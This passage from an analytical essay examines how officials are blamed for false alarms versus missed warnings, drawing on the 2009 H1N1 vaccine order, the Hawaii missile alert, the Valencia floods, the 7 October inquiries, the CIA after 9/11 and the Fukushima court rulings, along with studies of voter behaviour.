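During the next swine flu alarm, in 2009, France's health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of vaccine against H1N1, a new strain already spreading around the world. The strain proved mild for most people, and fewer than one in ten French residents took the vaccine. The government cancelled 50 million doses, parliament held inquiries, and Bachelot became a symbol of waste. She still stayed in the cabinet, in a different ministry, until 2012.

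Her reputation recovered in the spring of 2020, when Covid-19 reached France and hospitals ran short of masks. Commentators remembered that she had built up a large stock of them as minister, and some of her former critics admitted that they had been unfair to her. She returned to government that July as culture minister. A different pandemic had vindicated her more than ten years later, which no minister could have counted on in 2009. The 2009 virus also did come and kill people, so her case was not a pure false alarm. She had apparently overestimated its severity and the public's willingness to be vaccinated.

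On 13 January 2018, during a drill, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the islands. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. It fired the employee, and its head resigned. The governor, David Ige, apologised and won re-election that November.

The false alarm in Hawaii lasted less than an hour but ended careers within weeks. As in 1976, the elected leader kept his support while people below him lost their jobs. But much of the blame was for incompetence. The employee who sent the alert said he had believed the attack was real, while his colleagues knew it was an exercise, and the agency was slow to correct the mistake. The public may judge an official less harshly if she orders action after weighing a disputed 5% risk.

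In 1998 Smith Dharmasaroja, a former head of Thailand's meteorological department, warned that a tsunami could strike the country's south-western coast. Officials worried about tourism, critics called him a scaremonger, and the government sidelined him for the warning. After a tsunami killed more than 5,000 people in Thailand on 26 December 2004, the prime minister brought him back to set up a national warning system.

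Smith bore F, the blame for a false alarm, for six years, although his warning was correct. He recovered his standing because the authorities had not acted on the warning and everyone then saw the wave. He would probably have recovered it even if they had acted, since a tsunami is still visible when it reaches an evacuated beach. The regulator who closes forty plants can't be vindicated this way, because closing them prevents the event that would prove her right. Smith's case is also remembered because the disaster came, whereas nobody keeps a list of officials who lost influence over warnings that were never confirmed.

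### Whether voters reward prevention

Elected leaders seem to have escaped the worst of the blame in these cases, but they also care about votes, which researchers can study in much larger numbers. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county-level results from the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal disaster spending. They compared changes within each county over time, adjusting for national swings, to see whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more.

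Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per resident gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency training, had no detectable effect on votes. Yet preparedness was far better value than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in all. These are averages over past projects, and further projects might save less. The government nevertheless spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

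The estimated effect of preparedness was close to zero, so voters neither punished nor rewarded it. This supports the claim that preventing a disaster brings a politician no credit. It is only weak evidence about F, because preparedness cost less than a dollar a year per American and most people had no reason to resent it.

The contrast with relief may also have less to do with timing than it first appears. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no more than preparedness spending did. Voters may have rewarded politicians for sending them money. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which was too little to test this explanation.

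Voters may also withhold credit out of suspicion, as in Gailmard and Patty's model, where they cannot see a politician's motives. In a simplified version with invented numbers, 20 mayors out of 100 are corrupt and always raise spending on flood defences, because the contracts enrich their friends. The 80 honest mayors raise it only when engineers privately report a serious danger, which happens to one in ten of them each year. Each year, then, 20 corrupt mayors and 8 honest ones increase spending. A voter who sees an increase should conclude that there is a 71% chance that the mayor is corrupt, up from 20%.

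An honest mayor with an alarming report can foresee that spending more on flood defences would make people suspect him of corruption, and he may decide against it to protect his reputation. If other honest mayors do the same, higher spending on defences becomes an even stronger sign of corruption. Relief spending avoids this problem because after a flood everyone can see why an honest mayor would spend.

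Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) challenged the idea that the public is unwilling to back prevention. The *Journal of Politics* published their paper in April 2026 as *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said the government should put prevention first, and 20% said relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

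The experiment most relevant to blame asked respondents to judge a governor seeking re-election. Each respondent judged four versions of the governor, covering every combination of increasing or not increasing spending on prevention and on relief. The researchers told respondents that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for any increase. Increasing spending on prevention still raised support, by 3.3 times as much as increasing spending on relief. The share of respondents who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

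Survey respondents don't have to pay for what they say they support, so the researchers also looked at real votes. They found eleven state referendums between 1990 and 2022 that legislatures had put to voters at general elections and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period. With only eleven votes, one more defeat would have erased the difference, and some of the votes were held shortly after a disaster. Still, the results don't suggest that voters resist paying for prevention when asked directly.

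Gilens and colleagues argued that voters in the earlier study may not have rewarded preparedness because they never heard about it. News organisations cover disaster relief, but few people learn that a county has strengthened its levees. If so, the two sets of findings are compatible, since voters can support prevention and still give no credit for spending they don't know about.

Healy and Malhotra had themselves found a hint of this. In the late 1990s a well-publicised federal programme, Project Impact, gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 points better in the counties taking part than elsewhere, though the researchers could not rule out other causes. Gilens and colleagues noted similar evidence from a flood in a large American city, where residents' views of how well the government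 had prepared their neighbourhood were linked to whether they opposed the mayor.

In Miller and Reeves's survey experiments, elected executives gained most from avoiding a crisis, which supports the same conclusion. But the researchers told respondents that the executive had avoided one, which the public usually can't know outside an experiment.

The evidence on suspicion is less clear. Gilens and colleagues asked people to rate reasons for preferring relief to prevention, and the risk that officials would misuse prevention money ranked below several others. This result makes widespread distrust a less likely explanation for low spending on prevention. It doesn't refute Gailmard and Patty's model, because respondents were judging an imaginary governor whose honesty they did not particularly doubt.

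### From floods to risks that nobody has seen

None of these studies tested how voters treat a politician after a false alarm. The governor in the experiment had spent money on prevention, but respondents did not learn whether a disaster followed. Nicholas Short, one of the three researchers, told Georgia Tech that officials need not expect a backlash if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it, and they explain why it is needed. The first condition is hard to meet after a false alarm, because opponents will say the spending was wasteful and people who supported it beforehand may agree.

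Floods and storms also recur, which gives officials who prepare for them chances to be proved right that novel risks don't offer. A mayor who strengthens a levee may see it hold within a few years, and residents can compare their town with one downstream. Public attention even to known dangers fades between disasters, and a danger that has never caused one may not attract even temporary attention. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents listed repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their main concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, but Healy and Malhotra took them as a sign that even Katrina had raised interest in preparedness only temporarily.

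Support for prevention may depend less on personal experience than this implies. Gilens and colleagues found that it remained strong in 2023, after Covid-19 had become less prominent, and that it was nearly the same for natural disasters as for disease. Earlier research they cited found no link between people's exposure to disasters and their views on spending. If people favour prevention as a general principle, they might extend it to an unfamiliar danger. But every respondent already knew that floods, storms and epidemics happen, so nobody had to decide whether the danger was real, which is usually what people argue about when a risk is novel. Gailmard and Patty's problem would also be worse for a novel risk, because voters would have no past disasters from which to judge whether a politician's alarm was honest.

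The type of action also matters. A levee or a stock of vaccine spreads its cost over taxpayers, and the costs the governor imposed in the experiment were broadly similar. Closing forty plants would concentrate the cost on their workers and owners. Gilens and colleagues acknowledged that people strongly oppose some climate policies when they notice the personal cost, and that support for different measures against the same threat can vary greatly. Their results are therefore a better guide for an official who wants money to prepare for a novel catastrophe than for one who wants to stop the activity that might cause it.

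## Estimating what a miss costs when the hazard was known

In 1976, officials feared being blamed if they missed a pandemic. What happened to people who missed other familiar dangers suggests they had some reason to. Surprise attacks, hurricanes, fires and floods all have long histories, and in each of the six disasters below, somebody in authority also had a warning before people began to die.

| Event | Warning available | Who lost office, and how soon | Reason given | Who stayed |
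|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | A "war warning" ten days earlier | Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, about ten days | Failure to prepare | President Franklin Roosevelt; the army chief of staff, George Marshall |
| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | Intelligence pointing to an attack | Generals Eli Zeira and David Elazar, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, about six months | An inquiry's findings against the generals; public anger at Meir | The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, until the government fell in June 1974 |
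| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Forecasts days ahead | Michael Brown, head of the federal emergency agency, two weeks | He said he had become a distraction, after criticism of the relief effort | President George W. Bush; Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco; New Orleans's mayor, Ray Nagin |
| Maui fire, 2023 | Warnings of high winds and fire danger | Herman Andaya, the county's emergency chief, nine days | Health, by his own account | The mayor, Richard Bissen |
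| Hamas attack on Israel, 7 October 2023 | A Hamas attack plan, obtained over a year earlier | The head of military intelligence, Aharon Haliva, ten months; the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, 17 months | Responsibility for the failure | The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as caretaker in November 2026 |
| Valencia floods, 2024 | The highest rain alert, that morning | The regional minister Salomé Pradas, three weeks; the regional president, Carlos Mazón, one year | A reshuffle; "mistakes" | Mazón kept his seat in the regional parliament |

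### What officials lose office for

Officials lose their posts after a disaster for missing the warning, handling the emergency badly, or misleading people about it afterwards. A regulator deciding whether to close forty plants has to worry mainly about the first, because if an accident happens she can still hope to handle the emergency well, and she doesn't plan to mislead people about it.

In the three military cases, the generals and admirals lost their posts for missing the warning. On 27 November 1941 the US Navy Department sent Admiral Kimmel a dispatch that was "to be considered a war warning", although it named possible targets in South-East Asia rather than Hawaii. Japanese aircraft attacked his fleet ten days later and killed about 2,400 Americans. The government relieved Kimmel and Short, the army commander in Hawaii, before any full inquiry. In January 1942 a presidential commission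 accused both of dereliction of duty. Four years later a congressional committee reduced that to errors of judgement, but both men had long since retired.

Zeira ran Israeli military intelligence in 1973 and maintained that Egypt and Syria would not attack, despite intelligence to the contrary. A commission led by the chief justice, Shimon Agranat, found that he had neglected his duty, and he resigned. Elazar, the chief of staff, left the same month.

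Fifty years later the same two posts changed hands after another surprise attack. Haliva resigned in August 2024 and Yaron Finkelman, who commanded the Gaza front, resigned the following March, according to the Washington Examiner's *IDF removes and censures officers over failures leading to Oct. 7 attack*. In November 2025 the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, also removed both from reserve duty. He punished named officers even though he called the attack a "severe, resounding, systemic failure" (Al-Monitor, 2025), and people often expect blaming the system to protect individuals. The punishment was largely symbolic by then, because most of the officers had already left.

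Brown and Andaya lost their posts over how they handled the emergency. Brown's critics objected to how slowly help reached the survivors. Nobody held him responsible for the hurricane, or for levees built long before he joined the agency. Andaya decided not to sound Maui's sirens as fire approached the town of Lahaina, because he thought people would mistake them for a tsunami alarm and run uphill towards the flames. He resigned the day after defending that decision in public.

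In a fast disaster, failing to heed a warning and mishandling the response can be the same failure. Spain's weather agency issued its highest alert for rain on the morning of 29 October 2024. Valencia's government sent a warning to residents' phones more than 12 hours later, according to DW's *Spain regional chief resigns over Valencia flood response* (2025). The Irish Times' *‘I made mistakes’* (2025) reports that dozens of people had already died by then, and that Mazón, the regional leader, had spent nearly four hours that day at lunch with a journalist. The flood killed 229 people in the region.

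The newspaper Ara reported in February 2026 that Mazón's press chief had admitted lying about where Mazón was on the day of the flood. In March prosecutors saw too little evidence to pursue Mazón over the flood itself. In September the same prosecution service was considering whether he had given false testimony to the Spanish parliament, according to El Plural's *La Fiscalía estudia si Mazón cometió un delito de falso testimonio* (2026). An official who isn't prosecuted over a disaster may therefore still risk prosecution for what he said about it.

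That danger shouldn't count fully towards M, the blame for a miss, because an official can avoid it by telling the truth. Bad handling shouldn't count fully either when there is time to prepare a good response. If we leave both out, most of the remaining evidence comes from armed forces and intelligence services, whose main job is to foresee an attack. It is weaker evidence about a civilian regulator, who has many other jobs.

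### Operational heads and elected leaders

Elected leaders lost office less often than the people who ran operations for them, and those who did lose it usually lost it later. Of the eight elected leaders in the table, only Meir and Mazón resigned over the disaster. Roosevelt won another election in 1944, Bush served out his term, and Nagin won re-election nine months after Katrina. Blanco did not seek another term.

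Part of the reason is that leaders can dismiss subordinates. Mazón dropped Pradas, his minister for justice and the interior, within a month of the flood and then stayed in office for almost another year, arguing that he had to lead the reconstruction. He also said that nobody could have foreseen the scale of the flooding, and The Star's *A year on, leader of Spain's Valencia region quits over floods* (2025) reports that he blamed the national weather agency and the river authority for poor warnings. The argument for inaction relies on these two defences, lack of precedent and shared responsibility.

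They didn't keep him in office. Protesters marched every month, and more than 50,000 turned out just before the first anniversary. In a poll that DW cited, 71% of Valencia residents wanted him to go. No court or inquiry had found against him when he resigned on 3 November 2025, days after victims' relatives shouted abuse at him at a memorial service.

The surprise attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023 allow a closer comparison, because the same law on inquiries applied to both. Yonatan (2026) explains in *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* that only the government can set up a state commission of inquiry, but the president of the Supreme Court appoints its members. Meir's government set one up within two months of the 1973 attack. The commission's first report, the following April, criticised generals and largely spared ministers. Many Israelis rejected that distinction, and Meir resigned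 within days, although she had led her party through an election only that winter.

Netanyahu said in October 2023 that everyone would have to give answers, "including me", but only after the war. Three years later his government had not established a state commission. Halevi, Haliva, the former head of the Shin Bet security service and the former defence minister all wanted one. Yonatan describes Netanyahu as the only senior figure from that day who had not endorsed a commission.

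The contrast between Meir and Netanyahu suggests that a leader who controls whether an inquiry takes place can make a failure harder to attribute to him, or at least delay being held responsible. But the absence of an inquiry can't fully explain the contrast. The 1973 war ended in under three weeks, while the war in Gaza lasted two years and gave Netanyahu a reason to ask for delay. The 1974 commission also didn't blame Meir, so public anger seems to have done more than its findings to remove her.

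Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority in the election of 27 October 2026, but the opposing bloc didn't win one either, so he stayed on as caretaker while his rival Gadi Eisenkot tried to form a government. Voters had many reasons besides the attack. Eisenkot's bloc had promised an immediate inquiry, then appeared to set the bill aside. Levaton's *Eisenkot bloc puts Oct. 7 probe on backburner* describes the anger of bereaved families who accused the bloc of breaking its word. Parliament took a first step towards the inquiry later in November, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026). Netanyahu has also offered to accept an inquiry under a unity government if it is headed by a judge whom both sides approve, as The Times of Israel's *In U-turn, Netanyahu says he agrees to Oct. 7 state inquiry* reports.

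The objection to the argument for inaction assumes that survivors investigate. In Israel, survivors tried to, but after three years politicians had still not let them.

### How a written duty changes the risk

The Valencia courts have considered two people with different legal duties in the same disaster. Pradas was legally in charge of the emergency and chaired the centre that coordinated the response. Mazón was her superior, but regional law gave him no specific duties in running an emergency.

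Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge investigating the deaths, wanted to investigate Mazón for manslaughter, but only the region's High Court could do that because he still had a seat in the regional parliament. Ara's *The Valencian High Court of Justice rejects charging Mazón now* (2026) reports that she described his conduct as "negligent inactivity". In March 2026 the High Court unanimously refused to investigate him. According to El Cronista, Spanish law punishes someone for a death caused by inaction only if that person had a legal duty to prevent it, and the court found that Mazón had none. The judges said his long lunch might matter politically or morally without being a crime. Ara's *The Valencian High Court of Justice confirms its refusal to indict Mazón* reports that the court later dismissed appeals against the decision.

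Ruiz Tobarra also suggested that Mazón might have intervened in sending the phone alert. He would then have acted rather than failed to act, and might have been liable even without a special duty. The High Court called this conjecture. Yet by this reasoning, a leader who stays away from the emergency room may be legally safer than one who goes in and makes a mistake.

Pradas, whose duty was written down, has no such protection. She and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, were still under investigation in September 2026, when Mazón's lawyer filed a defence of him. The lawyer argued that the alert would not have saved most of those who died after it, because it told people to avoid travelling rather than to go upstairs. La Nueva España's *La jueza de la dana cree que la "tesis exculpatoria" de Mazón* (2026) reports the judge's reply that this argument strengthened the case against Pradas, who had authorised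 the message.

No court has convicted Pradas, but the legal process is itself a large part of the harm to her. More than 500 witnesses had testified by March 2026. In late November, over two years after the flood, she offered to give the judge information about a leaked recording, according to Público's *La exconsellera Pradas se ofrece al juzgado para informar del audio filtrado* (2026).

A written duty to warn therefore makes a miss easier to attribute to whoever holds the duty, and can make it harder to attribute to a superior who doesn't. It should make the holder more willing to act. It also gives politicians a reason to write such duties into other people's jobs but not their own. Hood described this way of designing an organisation. The regulator with the forty plants would be in Pradas's position, and the minister above her in Mazón's.

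### Misses that ended no careers

The table lists six disasters that all ended somebody's career, because those are the disasters people remember and write about. It cannot show how many other officials missed a warning and kept their jobs.

Cyclone Nargis, one of the missing cases, killed about 138,000 people in Myanmar in May 2008, several times as many as the six disasters in the table combined. India's weather service had warned Myanmar's officials roughly two days before it struck. The military government stayed in power, and Thein Sein, the prime minister who led the official response, became president in 2011. Many people survived who could blame the generals, but they had no free press, independent court or fair election through which to do so. A more severe disaster increases the penalty for a miss only where people have some means of imposing it.

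Some officials also keep their posts after the best-known failures. Shlomi Binder headed the Israeli army's operations division on 7 October 2023 and later became chief of military intelligence. Ynet's *IDF ousts commanders over Oct. 7* reports that Zamir reprimanded him but let him finish his term. The heads of the air force and navy were also reprimanded and kept their posts. A table that lists only the most prominent departures therefore overstates how likely a senior officer was to lose his post.

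Some departures would have happened anyway. Al-Monitor reported that Oded Basiuk, who led the operations directorate during the attack, had resigned, but Ynet and the Washington Examiner reported that he had completed his term. If that is right, he didn't lose that post because of the miss. The miss may still have kept him from getting another, since the Defence Ministry had been considering him for senior roles. Netanyahu dismissed the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, in November 2024 after they had fallen out over the conduct of the war, so his dismissal is poor evidence that he was punished for the miss.

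A fair estimate would start with a list of every disaster above a certain size that followed a written warning, rather than a list of dismissals. Researchers would then identify everyone who had received the warnings and compare how many left office with the normal turnover in the same posts, since many ministers and generals would leave within two or three years anyway. The six cases can't replace such a count, but they do show that losing office is a realistic prospect for the head of the responsible agency, at least in a democracy.

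### What the cases imply for the threshold

Most of these officials lost a post and much of their reputation. None of those in the table had gone to prison over the disaster by November 2026. Sencer also lost his post after the false alarm of 1976, so the worst ordinary outcome is similar for a miss and a false alarm. The two differ mainly in how likely that outcome is and in the risk of prosecution, which is greater when people have died.

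We can put this into the formula by counting the loss of a senior post as 1. Suppose one agency head in five who raises a costly false alarm loses the post (an invented figure) and the rest lose nothing, so F is 0.2. Suppose also that anyone held responsible for a miss loses the post, so M is 1. If a is 0.8, everyone able to assign blame survives, and there is an even chance of proving that an averted danger was real, the threshold is 0.2/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 22%. If the risk of prosecution doubled M, the threshold would fall to about 12%, the same as for the known hazard in the earlier table.

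Attributability seems to be lower for elected leaders. If a were 0.25, matching the two resignations among eight leaders, the threshold would rise to 57%. But false alarms also seem to harm elected leaders less, as with Ford in 1976, and halving F to 0.1 would lower the threshold to 33%. The cases are too few and too selected to support exact figures, but a minister may well have less reason than an agency head to act on the same warning.

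The regulator's staff put the chance of an accident at 5%. With M at 1 and a at 0.8, that is enough only if a false alarm carries no more than about a 4% risk of losing her post. Closing forty plants unnecessarily probably carries a higher risk. Many actions against known hazards carry a much lower one, because officials often issue weather warnings and the public is used to some proving unnecessary. If an unneeded phone alert carried a 1% risk of dismissal, the threshold for sending one would be only about a 1% chance of disaster.

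By that reckoning, fear of blame should have led Valencia's officials to warn people hours earlier. Ruiz Tobarra wrote that "absurd" legal arguments about confining people to their homes had delayed the message, as had arguments about its wording. The officials may have feared exceeding their powers, or they may not have grasped how dangerous the flood had become. If they had not grasped the danger, the prospect of punishment could not have made them act sooner, because they did not yet think that waiting was a mistake.

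## Whether novelty or shared responsibility excuses a miss

The officials who lost their posts over Pearl Harbor or the Valencia floods had missed dangers that everyone recognised, but the regulator with forty plants faces an accident that has never happened. If it happens, she can say that nobody could have foreseen it, and that dozens of other people knew as much as she did and also did nothing. The argument for inaction holds only if at least one of these defences works. People in authority tried both after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and the COVID-19 pandemic.

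### The claim that nobody could have predicted 11 September

Five days after hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, President George W. Bush said that "no one could have conceivably imagined" suicide bombers doing such a thing. The following May his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said she didn't think anybody could have predicted the use of a hijacked airplane "as a missile". *A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011) quotes both remarks as examples of how a government can try to reduce blame by stressing how unlikely an attack was.

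US officials had warnings before the 9/11 attacks. On 6 August 2001 President Bush's daily intelligence brief included an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", which mentioned signs of preparation for hijackings. In 2000 and 2001 the CIA also received reports from credible sources about Khalid Shaykh Muhammad, who planned the attacks. They alleged, among other things, that he was sending terrorists to the United States to work for Osama bin Laden. These details come from the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), which acknowledges that the importance of such reports is easier to see in hindsight.

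The CIA even knew the names of two of the hijackers. In January 2000 its officers learned that one of them had an American visa, and in March they learned that the other had flown to Los Angeles. Between 50 and 60 people read at least one of six cables about the pair's travels. Nobody put the two men on the State Department's watchlist until late August 2001.

None of these warnings described aircraft flying into buildings, so Rice's remark was narrower than it sounded. Officials had foreseen an al-Qaeda attack inside the United States, but the method surprised them. Almost any disaster is unprecedented when described in enough detail. The regulator has a better claim to novelty as a defence than Rice did, because an accident at one of her plants would be new even in general terms.

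In Legal Planet's *Three Ways of Dodging Responsibility*, the law professor Dan Farber treats "no one could have foreseen this" as a standard evasion. He argues that some reliable source always seems to have foreseen the risk. Before Hurricane Katrina, for example, the US Army Corps of Engineers' own laboratory had shown that high water could undercut levees on the region's soils. Texas had serious winter blackouts ten years before those of 2021, and its regulators had heard repeated calls to weatherproof the power system.

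That pattern is partly an effect of hindsight. Suppose experts send a government 200 serious written warnings over ten years and two of them prove right. Inquiries into both disasters will find a warning on file, but an official reading the warnings as they arrived would have seen only one in a hundred come true. Each warning shows that somebody imagined the danger, but whether the official should have acted on it depends on how it compared with the other 199.

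### Whether people accept improbability as an excuse

McGraw and colleagues tested whether people consider how likely an attack was when they blame a government for failing to prevent it. They first asked 60 students how the Department of Homeland Security should set its budget. While 55% wanted it to balance the likelihood of each attack against the consequences, only 1% wanted it to concentrate on the attacks for which the public would blame it most.

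In the first study, 111 Princeton students rated how much they would blame the government for failing to stop attacks on six landmarks, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The average was 3.50 for a hijacked airplane and 2.90 for a truck bomb. At the end of the session, the students rated how likely terrorists were to attempt each attack, from 0 to 10. The average was 3.69 for the airplane and 4.70 for the truck bomb. On average, they would blame the government more for the attack they thought less likely. The correlation between a student's blame ratings and likelihood ratings was below 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

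The researchers told half the students that each attack would kill about 50 people and the other half about 300. This made no difference to blame, perhaps because each student saw only one death toll and had nothing to compare it with. In the third study, 115 adults looked at twelve attacks ranging from a cyber attack to a nuclear bomb, and separate groups rated blame, severity and likelihood. The more severe one group rated an attack, the more another group tended to blame the government for it (a correlation of 0.91). Likelihood again had no significant relationship with blame.

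The second study surveyed 293 members of the Decision Analysis Society, who should have been especially hard to mislead because they often weigh probabilities for a living. Some rated how much they would blame the government for each of fourteen attacks, while others rated how likely each attack was. All of them then rated how much budget priority each attack should have. Priority had an average correlation of 0.63 with blame and only 0.23 with likelihood. Rating blame first could have led the first group to give it more weight when setting priorities, but the second group had just rated likelihood and it still influenced them much less.

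In the fourth study, 180 adults judged the twelve attacks again, and half of them also saw a ranking of the attacks by likelihood that the researchers attributed to experts. People setting budgets used the ranking, and the correlation between an attack's priority and its likelihood was 0.67 with it and 0.03 without it. People assigning blame ignored the ranking, and the correlation between blame and likelihood was about zero either way.

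This suggests that the regulator's figure of one in twenty, supplied by her staff, may persuade people beforehand that closing forty plants is excessive, yet do nothing for her reputation if the accident happens. However, the fourth study had only about 18 people in each group, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect on blame, and even the effect on budgets was only just statistically significant. All the attacks were imaginary, and the participants, none of whom were policymakers, blamed "the government" rather than a particular official.

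An improbable event is also different from a novel one. When these studies were run, the students already knew that terrorists had flown airliners into buildings. McGraw and colleagues attribute the extra blame for the airplane attack to how upsetting people find it. But the students may have thought that a government that had suffered such an attack once had no excuse for missing the next. If so, the result suggests that a lack of precedent does reduce blame. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary whether an attack had happened before, which none of the four studies did.

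### Many hands at the CIA

Senior officials kept their posts after the September 11 attacks. Bush won re-election in 2004 and then made Rice secretary of state. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, stayed almost three more years, resigned in 2004, and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. After Pearl Harbor, by contrast, the government removed the two commanders in Hawaii within about ten days.

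In 2002 a joint congressional inquiry asked the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, to decide whether any officers deserved awards or should answer for their failures. In June 2005 his team reported that it had found no crime or misconduct, but concluded that some officers had not worked with reasonable skill and diligence. The team recommended that a board of outsiders review several of them, including the successive heads of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, and Tenet for failing to settle a dispute between the CIA and the National Security Agency.

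The board never met because Porter Goss, Tenet's successor, rejected the recommendation in October 2005. Michael Hayden, who followed Goss, reread the report and kept to that decision. When Congress forced him to publish a summary, he told employees that the officers had worked "flat out" with inadequate resources, that nobody had accused them of misconduct, and that the inspector general had found "no single point of failure" (Hayden (2007), in *CIA Director's Statement on the Release of the 9/11 IG Report*). None of these reasons depends on the attack having been unforeseeable. Bush and Rice had publicly cited the attack's novelty, but the defence inside the CIA was that too many people had contributed to the failure to single out a few.

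So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, because that ignores how little she may have controlled. He also rejected holding the whole organisation responsible, because that fails to distinguish between members who did very different things. He argued for judging each official separately, by asking whether that person's act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. Ignorance does not excuse an official who was negligent in not knowing.

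Helgerson's team had prepared an answer to the defence. Where a whole process had failed, they wanted the board to examine the managers with the authority to oversee and correct it, because the systemic nature of a failure "should not absolve responsible officials". This comes closer to holding those at the top responsible than Thompson would have liked, but it covers only what those managers had the power to fix. In reply, *Statement of George J. Tenet* (Tenet, 2007) pointed out that the same inspector general's office had described the Counterterrorist Center as "well-managed" only weeks before the attacks.

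If blame had been divided equally among 55 readers of the cables, attributability for each would have been about 0.02. Under the formula, with M at 10, everyone surviving and e at 0.1, none of them would have had a blame-based reason to take an action as costly as closing forty plants, even if they were certain of the attack. But asking the State Department to put a name on a watchlist costs almost nothing. If a mistaken request carried a hundredth of the blame of a mistaken closure, the threshold for acting would be about 5%. Fear of blame is therefore a poor explanation of why nobody passed on the two names. The inspector general's team attributed the failure to overwork, confusion about whose job it was, and bad management.

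Who controls the process matters too, as it did in Israel after 2023. Two CIA directors decided whether the agency's own officers should face a review. Hayden also removed from the published summary anything, including job titles, that would identify an officer below the head of a centre. National Review (2007) complained in an editorial that without the board nobody would face discipline. The public still doesn't know the names of most of the people who read the cables.

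### How Japanese courts judged Fukushima

After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident, investigators could identify who had received a particular warning and what each person had done with it. In 2002 a Japanese government body published a long-term assessment of the chance of major earthquakes. In 2008 a subsidiary of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the plant's operator, used the assessment to estimate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant.

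The Asahi Shimbun's *'Angry' court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs' inaction* (2022) gives the dates of the executives' responses to this estimate. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to check the figure and did not start on defences. His superior, Ichiro Takekuro, agreed in August. In February 2009 the chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and the president, Masataka Shimizu, attended a meeting where a possible tsunami of about 14 metres was mentioned. The company had still not built the defences on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake sent a wave of up to 15 metres over the plant and three reactors melted down.

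If the regulator left her forty plants running and commissioned more research, she would be doing what Muto did. Whether he had a good excuse depended on foreseeability, meaning whether the executives could and should have predicted a tsunami that large. Japanese judges have disagreed about that question for years.

Prosecutors at first declined to bring a criminal case. A citizens' panel twice voted to overrule them, according to *News Watch*, the newsletter of CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power. Court-appointed lawyers therefore prosecuted Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto for negligence over the deaths of 44 patients during or after evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and an appeal court agreed. Katsumata died in October 2024, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final. The court reasoned, according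 to Newsday, that the 2002 assessment was not reliable enough for anyone to have predicted such a tsunami from it.

A separate case initially had the opposite outcome. TEPCO shareholders sued on the company's behalf, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Shimizu, Takekuro and Muto to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, then worth almost 100 billion US dollars. The judges considered the assessment credible because the country's leading researchers had compiled it. They also held that operators had to guard against even a remote possibility of a nuclear accident, because one could lead to the "collapse of our nation". They called Muto's request for a second opinion a "failure to take action", and found that making the main buildings watertight would have taken about two years.

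In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court threw out the order. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge thought that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it did not give the company enough reason to rush to build defences. The law professor Yoichiro Hamabe, who supports the 2022 ruling, writes in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* that the High Court relied on uncertainty among seismologists and on the fact that the government's own disaster planners had not adopted the assessment. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court, and Hamabe wrote that July that the outcome was uncertain.

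The two courts considered the same document and the same four people, and neither court excused any of the four because colleagues shared the responsibility. The courts disagreed about how reliable a warning must be before a person has to act on it. The District Court held that the size of the possible disaster lowered that standard, much as it lowers society's threshold for closing the plants. The High Court required something closer to an official consensus.

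Novelty matters because of that second standard. When no similar disaster has occurred, a warning has to rest on extrapolation, experts are likely to disagree, and official planners are less likely to have adopted it. A court that requires a settled scientific view will therefore excuse most misses of novel risks, without ruling that novelty is an excuse. Hamabe also reports the High Court's remark that, now the disaster has occurred, courts should consider holding TEPCO's current directors liable if something similar happens again. On that view, the lack of a precedent would no longer excuse them.

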